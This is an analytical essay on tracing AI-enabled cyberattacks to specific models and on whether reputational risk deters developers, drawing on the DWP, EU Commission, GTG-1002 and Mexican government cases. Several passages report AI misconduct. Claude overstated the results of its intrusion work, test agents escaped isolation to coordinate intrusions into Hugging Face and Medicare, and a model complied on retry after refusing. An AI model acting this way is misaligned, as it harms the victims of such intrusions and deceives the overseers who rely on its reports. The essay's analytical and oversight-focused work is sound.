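# Tracing an Attack to a Specific AI Model, and Whether Fear of Being Named Deters Developers

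## What tracing an attack to a model means, and why reputation depends on it

Model attribution means identifying which artificial intelligence (AI) model was used in an attack, whereas attacker attribution means identifying the person, group or state that carried it out. Model attribution matters for policy because some people expect developers, the companies that train AI models, to prevent misuse in order to protect their reputations. This incentive can only work if someone connects the misuse to a particular developer's model.

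In late November 2026, attackers hit the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated an attack enabled by AI tools, and later in the same answer said "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports both statements alongside one from Downing Street, which said the same day only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. The government did not name a suspect, an AI model, or the agency that had made the assessment.

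Nothing published by 2 December had filled that gap. That day the Department for Work and Pensions announced, in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, that the platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, was back online. It called the incident a deliberate attack, did not mention AI and declined to speculate while the investigation continued. Canada's government had said that activity in its networks "appears to be" the work of attackers with AI-enabled tools, and the European Commission had confirmed an AI-driven attack in November. None of the three has said which AI tools the attackers used, according to KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register.

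### How an attacker uses a model

A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or of a cloud company, and users reach it over the internet through an account. Every request passes through machines the company controls, so the company can record it, refuse it or close the account.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies and cannot take them back.

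Session logs record a user's prompts, the model's answers and the commands the model ran. The developer of a hosted model can keep these logs, so it is often the only party able to say what happened. With an open-weight model, the only logs are those the user keeps on their own machine, if any.

An agent harness is the software that gives a model tools and carries out its commands. On its own, a model only produces text. The harness runs the scan or login attempt that the text calls for, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished or someone stops it.

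Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse: refusals the developer trains into the model, filters on requests and answers, and account bans. Trained refusals stay in the model when its files are copied, but filters on a company's servers and account bans protect only hosted models.

### The four questions inside "AI-enabled"

Burnham addressed only whether the attackers used AI at all, and he inferred his answer from their behaviour. That inference is reasonable. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen of attackers who run a model inside a harness. They work faster than unaided humans, search more exhaustively and adjust at once when an attempt fails. They are also noisy enough for defenders to notice easily, although the NCSC warned that later tools might prioritise stealth. Speed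 alone is weak evidence, since ordinary scripts have long sent requests faster than any person could. Rapid adjustment to each failure is better evidence, and may be what Burnham meant by "nature", though he did not explain the word. He also did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or had run the attack itself.

Tracing an attack to a model means identifying which model the attackers used, and which version of it. Investigators can identify the attackers' software without learning this, as the attack on the European Commission shows. The Commission detected the intrusion on 22 October. On 19 November its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, but he would not name the tool. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) adds that, according to a Politico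 report that morning, CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU institutions, had detected a program called ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) notes that ARTEX is a harness that users can connect to large language models, so detecting it does not reveal which company's model was choosing the commands.

Even the harness is hard to identify. After the first reports of misuse, ARTEX's author, who goes by Autumn-27, disowned the attacks and stopped publishing the code. But TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* describes copies, translations and rebranded versions still in circulation, and about 1,500 running instances counted by the security company Censys. The model's version also matters, because developers change safeguards between releases. A finding that names only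 a family of models does not show whether the safeguards that failed were current or had since been replaced.

An attack can be traced to an account only if the model is hosted, and even then the account may not identify the attackers. The NCSC found that attackers pair their harnesses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells access to one without the right to do so. Attackers who download a model leave no account to find. If they use a reseller, the developer's records may lead to the reseller but not show which of its customers carried out the attack.

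A model's causal contribution to an attack is the difference between what the attackers achieved and what they could have done without it. The NCSC's general view is that the weaknesses under attack are not new and that the tools the agents use "provide no new capability" to a typical attacker, but it credits the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", in speed, thoroughness and cost. If that holds for the DWP, the model probably made the attack quicker or cheaper rather than possible. That can still determine whether an attack happens, because an attacker who would never have spent three weeks looking for a forgotten password may well spend an afternoon's computing on it. The government has not explained how the attackers used AI, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the DWP attack would have happened without the model.

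None of these questions is about who carried out the attack. Regnier confirmed the use of AI but refused in the same briefing to discuss the attacker ("on the attribution, I will not go there"). Knowing the tool would not have helped him much in identifying the attacker, because the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use ARTEX. Police can also arrest a hacker and never learn which model the hacker used. The account question comes closest to linking the model to the attacker, since an account may lead to a person, but a stolen or resold account leads to the wrong one.

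### The argument from reputation

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, two scholars of law and economics, made the general argument for consumer goods in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They held that firms would often make their products safer even if nobody could sue them, because sales may fall when a product harms consumers. They thought that for many widely sold products, this pressure and safety regulation were strong enough that lawsuits might add little.

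The argument is strong when applied to AI. A developer sells to banks, hospitals and ministries that can switch to a rival within weeks. It recruits from a small pool of researchers, many of whom care about the effects of their work, and it depends on the patience of lawmakers who could restrict it. News linking its model to the shutdown of a pension service would hurt its standing with all of them. The developer knows its product better than any regulator does and can tighten a filter overnight, while a legislature needs years to pass a law that may be out of date by then. A bad reputation also follows a developer into countries where a statute does not apply.

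There is one large difference from consumer goods. The buyer of a dangerous heater fears for her own house, so she needs no sympathy for anyone else in order to stop buying. The victims of misuse are mostly strangers to the developer. The pensioner who could not log in may never have used the model that the attackers used, and the developer's paying customers were in no danger from it. For the developer to suffer, other people must learn of the harm and hold it responsible. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

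1. Someone notices that the attackers used AI.
2. Someone identifies the model.
3. The finding becomes public, with proof that its audience finds credible.
4. That audience blames the developer.
5. The developer expects all of this beforehand and acts on it, by spending money on safeguards or giving up sales.

They form a chain, so one weak premise reduces the loss that a developer has reason to expect, however sound the rest.

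At the DWP, the first premise held, at least as a judgement. The second had not been publicly established by 2 December, though the investigation was only days old and the investigators may know more than ministers have said. The third faces a non-technical obstacle, because victims have reasons to keep quiet. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, would not commit to disclosing the attack's full scope and origin, and argued that too much detail could help future attackers. The Commission detected an attack on its own organisation and confirmed it four weeks later, on the day Politico broke the story.

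Blame, the fourth premise, can fall on many parties besides the developer. In Parliament, the opposition's Helen Whately pointed out that the DWP's own annual report had listed cyber security as a high risk. The NCSC says that good basic practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which puts much of the responsibility on the victim. Burnham spoke about the technology as a whole, which he said was at a "tipping point". Eastern Eye's *'We're at the tipping point'* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, backed Burnham's call for international guardrails. Because no model was named, listeners could not connect the attack to Amodei's company, a rival or an open-weight model from somewhere else.

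That kind of general blame weakens the fifth premise too. If the public holds "AI" responsible, careful and careless developers share the damage, and neither gains much by spending more on safeguards than its competitors do. General blame may push the whole industry towards regulation, but that is a different pressure from the one the argument describes. However, the fifth premise concerns what developers expect, and a developer that overestimates its chance of exposure will take precautions even if investigators rarely identify anyone's model.

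### Proof for an investigator, a court and a newspaper reader

The third premise speaks of credible proof, and what is credible depends on what the person judging it has to decide.

An investigator has to decide what to block, whom to warn and which company to ask for records. A probable attribution is enough for these decisions, because a wrong guess usually wastes some hours and the investigator can revise it the next day. When CERT-EU said that attacks on other EU bodies were "highly likely" to have involved ARTEX, it gave defenders something to act on without claiming certainty. Burnham's "speed and nature" likewise supports a probable attribution, not a certain one. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautioned readers not to mistake the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

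A court can take someone's money or liberty, and it hears from an opponent whose job is to offer other explanations. In an English civil case the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the jury must be sure. Both sides can question where the evidence came from and whether anyone altered it. Someone suing a developer would have to prove which model was used and, in most claims, causal contribution, meaning that the model made a difference. The developer's lawyers could argue that the attackers would have managed as well with a rival's model or a free one, and quote the NCSC's remark about "no new capability" in support. A pattern of fast, adaptive requests at the target would be weak evidence of which model was used, since many models could have produced it.

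A newspaper reader only has to decide what to think, and rarely sees the evidence. Readers judge a claim by who makes it and how plainly they state it. Burnham made two statements, and the unqualified one was easier to print. Eastern Eye wrote that he had confirmed the use of AI, while LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* opened with the more cautious "likely". The reader's standard is therefore lower than the court's and easier to meet by accident. TechRadar put the line "ARTEX has another major victim" at the top of its story on the Commission, and noted a few lines later that nobody had confirmed an attribution.

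Reputation depends mostly on this last audience, though a developer's large corporate customers may want evidence closer to the investigator's before they cancel a contract. A developer can therefore lose business over a press report that no court would accept. If investigators identify its model on sound evidence but keep the finding to themselves, it may not lose any.

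## What developers can see in their own records, and what they have made public

The Department for Work and Pensions and the European Commission examined their attacks from the victim's end, where a model leaves faint traces. The developer of a hosted model works from the other end. It knows which of its models answered each request, down to the version. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a misuse report, meaning a document in which a developer describes malicious use of its own models, and covers December 2025 to August 2026. One of its cases concerns a bird flu researcher in a country where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic could tell that the researcher had worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and moved to Claude Haiku 4.5 after the company retired the older model. (It did not claim that the researcher meant any harm.)

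The developer can therefore easily identify which model was used in a session, which the victim cannot do, but it struggles to find out whether the session led to an attack, and on whom.

### How a developer gets from an account to an attack

An investigation begins with a signal, often an automated one. Developers run classifiers, programs that score requests for signs of prohibited use. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on altering the chikungunya virus, and staff looked further because a military research institute was to carry out the work. A high volume of activity can also be a signal. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that sustained activity eventually triggered detection of GTG-1002, the company's label for a hacking group that it attributes to the Chinese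 state. Other cases start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, which led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya.

Investigators then read the session logs. If the model ran inside an agent harness, they can follow much of the intrusion step by step. Users also reveal who they are. Iranian propagandists who used VPNs to hide their location repeatedly named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude.

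Operators usually use more than one account, so investigators also have to work out which accounts belong together. They look for shared network addresses, reused prompts, custom software and odd sign-up details. In Bangladesh, one operator rotated through 29 accounts and produced false news stories in fixed batches with a program called "fake_news_3.py". But these links can mislead, because many users buy access through resellers, and unrelated customers of the same reseller share its network addresses. Anthropic tied a pool of fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba and found that some of them also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two of Alibaba's competitors.

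Finally, investigators have to connect the sessions to events outside the developer's systems. The logs alone are not enough, because models misreport their own results. Anthropic found that during the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries, so a count of successes taken from the log would have been too high. The victim's records can correct such errors. If the log contains a login attempt on a particular server at a particular minute, and the server's owner finds the same attempt in its own records, the match is strong evidence that the intrusion took place and that the model took part in it.

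Anthropic has published a few matches between its logs and public material. A post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa was identical to text that Claude had written. In July 2026 Microsoft described a campaign that delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi, and Anthropic recognised the same method in the sessions of a group it considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Outsiders can read the post and Microsoft's account, but they can't see Anthropic's logs, so they have to trust its account of what the logs contain.

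### Where the records run out

All of this depends on the log still existing when someone looks for it. Under the terms the companies published in late 2025, OpenAI kept API requests for up to 30 days and Google kept them for 55, while Anthropic had just cut its period from 30 days to seven. Anthropic could keep requests its safety systems had flagged for up to two years. The companies revise these periods often, and their newest models may have different ones.

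Whether a developer keeps logs for seven days or 30 matters because victims can take weeks to disclose an attack. The European Commission confirmed its intrusion 28 days after detecting it. If the attackers had used a hosted model and its developer had first searched its records on the day of the announcement, a seven-day log would have held nothing from before the detection unless a classifier had flagged the activity at the time. A 30-day log would have held only two days of activity from before the detection.

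Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer discards requests and answers once it has replied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer such terms, which suit clients with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks. A filter can still refuse a request as it arrives, but the developer cannot read the session afterwards. The platform behind the chikungunya application used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its users' requests. It served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic learned about the operation partly because the people building the platform used other accounts for their own programming and referred there to the researchers as customers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users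 continued to reach Claude through partners with zero-retention terms.

A developer also loses sight of users who reach its model through another company. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own clouds, deal with the customers and run the machines, so Anthropic depends largely on them to notice misuse or pass on records. Sometimes even the user does not know which model is answering. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who used outside coding tools. An attacker among Moonshot's customers could have told the police in good faith that the model was Kimi. Anthropic's records would have led to one of the thousands of fraudulent accounts through which Moonshot sent the requests.

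Both accusations come from a competitor and rest on its own records. If they are true, the model name on a user's screen is poor evidence of which model produced the output. In the opposite fraud, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap "Claude" access and silently passed its customers' requests to a different model, so those customers' chat records would point to the wrong developer.

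Attackers can also steal access. Software identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a code that works like a password, and companies often leave these keys exposed in their apps and public code. Whoever finds one can sell it or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and Anthropic notes that the activity then appears to be the owner's. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties for a month using only stolen keys, and rotated them so that the traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The developer still knows that its model was used in these cases, though it may notice late.

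When attackers divide work between rival developers' models, each developer has records of only part of it. After the ban in May, the builders of the chikungunya platform modified it to send biology requests to models more permissive than Claude. Anthropic's records for those users would then stop where the sensitive part began. In a fraud case, a Chinese studio ran dating apps on which Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while another company's model suggested replies for human staff and a third model made the profile pictures. Anthropic could directly see only Claude's part, and it told the other developers about their models' roles. Splitting the work also makes it harder to judge how much each model contributed to the outcome. In other cases, a hosted model may only help build a system that then runs without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to engineer a national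 phone surveillance platform whose own AI runs on local machines, and banning his account did not stop the platform.

### GTG-1002 and the missing indicators

Anthropic published the best-known misuse report in November 2025. It wrote that in mid-September it had detected GTG-1002 using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the activity, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities.

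Anthropic's most quoted claim about the campaign was that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with humans stepping in for decisions such as whether to use a stolen password or which data to take. Anthropic based this figure on the pace and volume of requests and on patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, faster than anyone could type. That pace is good evidence that software was driving the model, but weaker evidence for a percentage, which depends on what counts as work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that humans had built the framework around Claude and that this had been the hardest part. He estimated that the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

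Klein also said the logs had helped attribute the attack. They showed that the operators worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He cited other evidence, including overlaps with the infrastructure of earlier Chinese groups, but said he could not disclose all of it.

Many security specialists were unimpressed, mainly because the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that let others recognise the same attacker. Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether they too had been victims. A security researcher who writes as djnn listed what such reports normally include, from the attackers' tools to the dates of their phishing emails, and complained in The Stack's *Backlash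 over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* that little of Anthropic's information was verifiable. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, gave the company credit for disclosing the attacks, but she wanted to know which tasks AI had truly accelerated and how often humans had intervened. She also asked for prompts, code samples and failures.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. Journalists at BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures and misuse.

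The critics treated the lack of public indicators and the lack of proof that the model was Claude as one complaint, but the two call for different remedies. Indicators would have helped defenders find the same intruders in their own networks. Private sharing meets that need for the companies that receive them, but a small company or foreign ministry that did not receive them had no way to check its own network. Indicators would not have shown that the model was Claude, because they describe the attackers' servers and tools, and GTG-1002 relied mostly on open-source hacking tools that anyone can download. To prove the model's part, Anthropic would have had to release excerpts from the sessions, and a victim would have had to confirm them against its own records. Anthropic named no victims, so outsiders could not ask one to do this.

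The public evidence that GTG-1002 used Claude is therefore the word of Anthropic, which makes Claude. It deserves some weight, because companies rarely make up reports of foreign spies misusing their products. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, thought Anthropic was trying to frighten lawmakers into regulating open-weight models "out of existence". He offered no evidence that the campaign had not happened, and a company can report a real event for selfish reasons.

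The non-profit MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry lists more than 20 techniques but cites the same single source for each, so it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. MITRE describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

### What later reports prove

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards or human investigators had identified the accounts. The team summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. Anthropic knew in all 832 cases that its own model had given the help. Outsiders can link almost none of the cases to an incident because the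 team anonymised the data, with the exception of GTG-1002, which they discuss by its label.

The accounts are also not a fair sample of attackers. Guru and colleagues picked them from a larger set of bans because their logs contained enough detail to classify. Users who revealed little are probably underrepresented, and those Anthropic never caught are missing. This matters for the study's main result, that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their ratings draw on activity in Anthropic's own chat service, coding agent and API, and they do not mention customers who reach Claude through a cloud company. The most careful attackers may not use hosted models at all. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that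 a Chinese state group wanting to stay hidden would have built something in-house, and she suspected that GTG-1002 wanted to be seen.

Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. This matters for tracing because a log is much easier to match with a victim's records when the model has worked inside the victim's network. When someone writes malware with a model, the log doesn't yet show a victim, and the malware may be used a month later, by someone else, or never.

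OpenAI's misuse report of October 2025 has the same limit. The Stack notes that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic a month later, mapped what it had seen to ATT&CK. The report describes users who had OpenAI's models write simple prototypes of command-and-control software, which attackers use to control infected computers remotely. OpenAI could establish that its models had helped write the code, but to learn whether anyone had used it, someone would have to find it on a victim's system or, as has happened in other cases, on the attacker's own machine.

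The September 2026 report partly answered the critics of GTG-1002. For many of its cases, Anthropic published indicators, including malware names, the network addresses attackers used and, for the dating apps, web domains and app identifiers. Outside evidence also supports some cases. In 2023 Forbidden Stories, a network of journalists, described a surveillance product from a company called S2T. The product's features closely resemble what Anthropic saw an account building with Claude in 2026. Such evidence helps identify who was behind an operation, but the account of Claude's role still depends on Anthropic's logs. Anthropic grades its confidence in who the attackers were, down to "low confidence" that one operator was a contractor for Chinese state security, but gives no such grade to its finding that they used Claude.

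The cases with the highest stakes are the hardest for outsiders to check. In the five biological cases, Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and most of the technical detail because the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. That was fair to the scientists, but it means that no other laboratory, journalist or government without access to Anthropic's information can test its account of what the model contributed. Anthropic did publish facts that embarrass it. In one surveillance case, Claude complied "across many sessions without intervention", and in another it refused a request but complied when the user tried again.

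### When the intruders were OpenAI's own agents

In two cases from 2026, the developer's own systems had broken in, so there was no customer to trace. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability.

Hugging Face could have learned a good deal without OpenAI's help. Its servers would have recorded what the intruders did and the addresses their requests came from, and the pace might have suggested that software was responsible, as it did at the DWP. The addresses might have led to a cloud company and then, with that company's cooperation or a court order, to OpenAI. Identifying the organisation would have been most of what was needed to affect its reputation, but it would not have shown which model was involved. Developers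 test versions that nobody outside has used, so there may be no public model to compare the traces with.

The Hugging Face case also shows how much an outsider can establish with access to a developer's records. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also examined the agents' reasoning, which a victim's server would never record. An investigator at Hugging Face would have seen a large number of requests but could not have counted the agents sending them.

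The other intrusion took far longer to surface. OpenAI's agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the Australian government learned of it in September. To name the model, the government would have had to notice the visit among the portal's ordinary traffic, recognise it as an intrusion and trace the address to OpenAI before its own logs expired, and it would still have needed OpenAI to say what had been running there. Without OpenAI's records, the government would most likely have found only a visit it couldn't explain.

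### Why a developer would tell anyone

Developers choose what to publish unless a law requires them to report. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that buyers will treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that sellers who foresee this will disclose what they know. Their argument gives a reason to expect developers to publish nearly everything.

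Suppose each seller knows the quality of its product, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A seller can prove its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, so every seller above 0.5 would gain by proving its quality. Buyers would then realise that only the lower half was still silent and would pay silent sellers 0.25, so every seller between 0.25 and 0.5 would also gain by proving its quality. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to prove its quality, and buyers assume that any silent seller's quality is 0.

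Reputational deterrence could work without any investigator tracing an attack, but the argument for this needs strong assumptions. If quality means how well a developer keeps attackers off its models, the developer with the fewest incidents would publish its record to stand out, the next best would follow, and a company that published nothing would look worst. For this to happen, disclosure has to be easy and readers have to be able to verify it, which most readers of the GTG-1002 report could not do. The audience also has to notice when a developer publishes nothing and draw the right conclusion. A bank choosing a supplier might ask why a developer has never issued a misuse report, but a newspaper reader is more likely to remember a developer that did issue one, as the company whose model the spies used.

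Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller is informed. In his model a seller may have learned nothing, and it cannot prove its ignorance. Buyers who meet silence cannot tell whether the seller is hiding bad news or has no news. Take the same evenly spread qualities, and let *q* be the probability that a seller knows nothing. The price *x* that buyers pay a silent seller is then an average over two groups, the ignorant sellers, worth 0.5 on average, and the informed sellers who are hiding a quality below *x*, worth *x*/2 on average:

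*x* = [0.5*q* + (1 − *q*) · *x* · *x*/2] / [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *x*]

The solution is *x* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). If a quarter of sellers know nothing, *x* is one third, and every informed seller with a quality below one third benefits from keeping quiet. If one seller in a hundred knows nothing, the threshold falls to about 0.09. When *q* is zero, no seller benefits from keeping quiet, as Grossman and Milgrom concluded.

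Dye's version fits AI misuse better, because developers often do not know whether their models were misused. Expired logs, zero-retention contracts, cloud resale and stolen keys all raise *q*. A developer that stays silent about something terrible then looks the same as one that never had the records. Awkwardly, the model also implies that a developer can make its silence easier to attribute to ignorance by keeping fewer records and investigating less. Publishing detailed reports has the opposite effect, because it shows that a developer can find misuse. After its reports of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic would have more trouble claiming ignorance than a competitor that had never published one.

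Anthropic and OpenAI do publish bad news, so hiding it is clearly not their only policy. They may want to help defenders, influence lawmakers or look responsible to investors. WDBO, a Florida radio station, noted that Anthropic was planning a stock-market listing when it released its September report. Outsiders cannot tell what either company has left out. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, and that it found no misuse of its most capable models apart from one case of a competitor copying its model. Dye's model would lead one to expect an informed company to publish a selection of the operations it caught, but an honest company with good detection could have published the same report.

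OpenAI's agents carried out both intrusions, but OpenAI had less room to stay silent in the Hugging Face case than in the Medicare case. Once Hugging Face had gone public, its investigators might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI themselves, and anyone who later learned of the link would have asked what OpenAI had known. OpenAI made the connection within four days. In the Medicare case, about three months passed before the government learned of the intrusion. It is unclear from the dates alone whether OpenAI knew early and kept quiet or found the intrusion late in its own records, and the Australian government could find out only by seeing those records.

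## Evidence recovered from attackers' own computers

A user's computer often holds a copy of the session logs kept by the AI developer. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex open files and run commands on the user's computer, while the model runs on the developer's servers. The agent also saves the conversation to disk there so that the user can resume the work later. Anyone who obtains the saved conversations can read them without the developer's help.

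Claude Code logs each prompt, answer and command in a plain text file. Each entry records the time to the millisecond, the user's working folder and the program's version. Entries for answers also include an identifier and the model's name and version, such as "claude-opus-4-6". Cisco Talos, the threat research team at the network company Cisco, reports that Codex, Google's Gemini and the coding assistant Cursor also leave prompt logs. It has collected many such files from attackers.

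The local files can also contain information the developer never sees. The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Compliance API lets organisations retrieve Claude Code transcripts from the company, but does not cover settings on the user's machine or anything done with other companies' models.

The harness copies the model's name into its log from the reply it receives, so the name is only as reliable as the server that sent the reply. If the attacker bought access from a reseller, the reply passed through the reseller's machines. A reseller that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, as the sellers of fake "Claude" access did, can put any name on the reply. Investigators can in principle settle a doubtful case by giving the reply's identifier to the developer, if the developer still has the record.

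### The Mexican government breaches

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, says that an attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026 and took data including 195 million taxpayer records. Its researchers were testing new ways to find traces that hackers leave online when they found publicly accessible material that included long conversations with Claude about the break-ins, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* stresses that the breaches came to light only because researchers recovered this material from the attacker's servers.

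The recovered material covered the use of two developers' models. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* cites Gambit's findings that the attackers sent more than 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands, and that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. Anthropic had inferred its comparable figure for GTG-1002 from the pace and volume of requests, whereas Gambit had the attackers' own files. The attackers had also built a program that passed stolen data through OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It produced 2,597 reports on 305 internal servers, and the attackers gave the reports to Claude. Gambit could see both sides of this exchange, unlike either developer.

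Anthropic said that it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved. This is good confirmation, since Anthropic could check its own records and would have had no reason to accept blame if its model had played no part in the breach. OpenAI also banned accounts and thanked Gambit, but it said its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its usage policies. According to Gambit, however, ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to move through the networks, which credentials to use and how likely detection was. The two accounts could both be true if OpenAI was describing only the requests its systems had recognised as hacking, because a request to summarise stolen files can look like ordinary office work. OpenAI made its statement in February, and Gambit published its technical report in April.

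Several of the alleged victims denied being breached. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, the state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority dismissed the claims. These denials concern whether the attacker got in and took data, and do not dispute that Claude was used in the attempt. Logs are weaker evidence of a breach than of which model was used, because models sometimes report successes that did not happen.

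Gambit asked Dragos, a specialist in the security of industrial equipment, to examine the files on one victim, the Monterrey area's water utility. Dragos analysed more than 350 items, mostly scripts that AI had written. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, agrees with Gambit that Claude did most of the technical work and that OpenAI's models mainly analysed the collected data. It also found that Claude had tried and failed to get into a system connected to the utility's industrial controls. Dragos relied on Gambit's material, so its analysis guards against misinterpretation but not against flaws in the material.

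This evidence let researchers identify the AI models, but not who the attacker was or how many people were involved. Live Science describes a small group, Check Point describes a single operator, and Dragos found no overlap with any group it tracks.

### Aur0ra and the question of whose name suffers

The ransomware gang Aur0ra accidentally left a server open to the internet. On it, Gambit found 28 chat sessions, dated 8 April to 21 May 2026, between the gang's hackers and the AI agent in Cursor. Reuters reported, in an article carried by Business Standard, that it had checked part of the chat data while it was still online. Gambit had withheld the victims' names, but Reuters identified six of them, including the Belgian cleaning products maker Christeyns and the German garage door manufacturer Teckentrup. The gang had listed another of the six, the insurance company Bayou Title, on the site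 where it publishes stolen data. None of the six responded to Reuters.

Journalists could not do this with GTG-1002, because Anthropic kept the logs and named no victims. Reuters could not tell from what it read how much easier the agent had made the break-ins, or whether each one had ended in data theft and an extortion attempt.

According to Gambit, the Cursor agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cursor built the harness and dealt with the user. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor after the last session but before Reuters published its story. Reuters wrote in its opening sentence that the hackers had used "SpaceX's AI coding assistant, Cursor". It mentioned Claude much further down, describing Sonnet 4.5 as more basic than Anthropic's best-known models. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph might have blamed SpaceX and would not have seen Anthropic mentioned.

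Cursor deserved some of the attention. The hackers were talking to its agent, so it was better placed than the model's developer to notice that a customer was breaking into other people's networks. But Anthropic had trained the model to refuse such requests. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, said that the agent had refused a handful of times but that the hackers had almost always got their way in the end. Cursor and Anthropic can each point to the other's share of the failure. Neither they nor SpaceX replied to Reuters.

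A developer whose model runs inside another company's product may therefore escape much of the publicity when safeguards fail, which would weaken reputational deterrence. The developer may still face some indirect pressure, because a company in Cursor's position can choose between rival models and might demand better safeguards from its supplier after bad press. That depends on the company blaming the model rather than its own monitoring, and caring more about safety than about how well the model writes code.

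### What the prompts reveal about the attacker and the model's share

Victims see the commands that reach their systems, but a session log also records what the attacker asked the model for. That makes it the best available evidence of how the model contributed to the attack.

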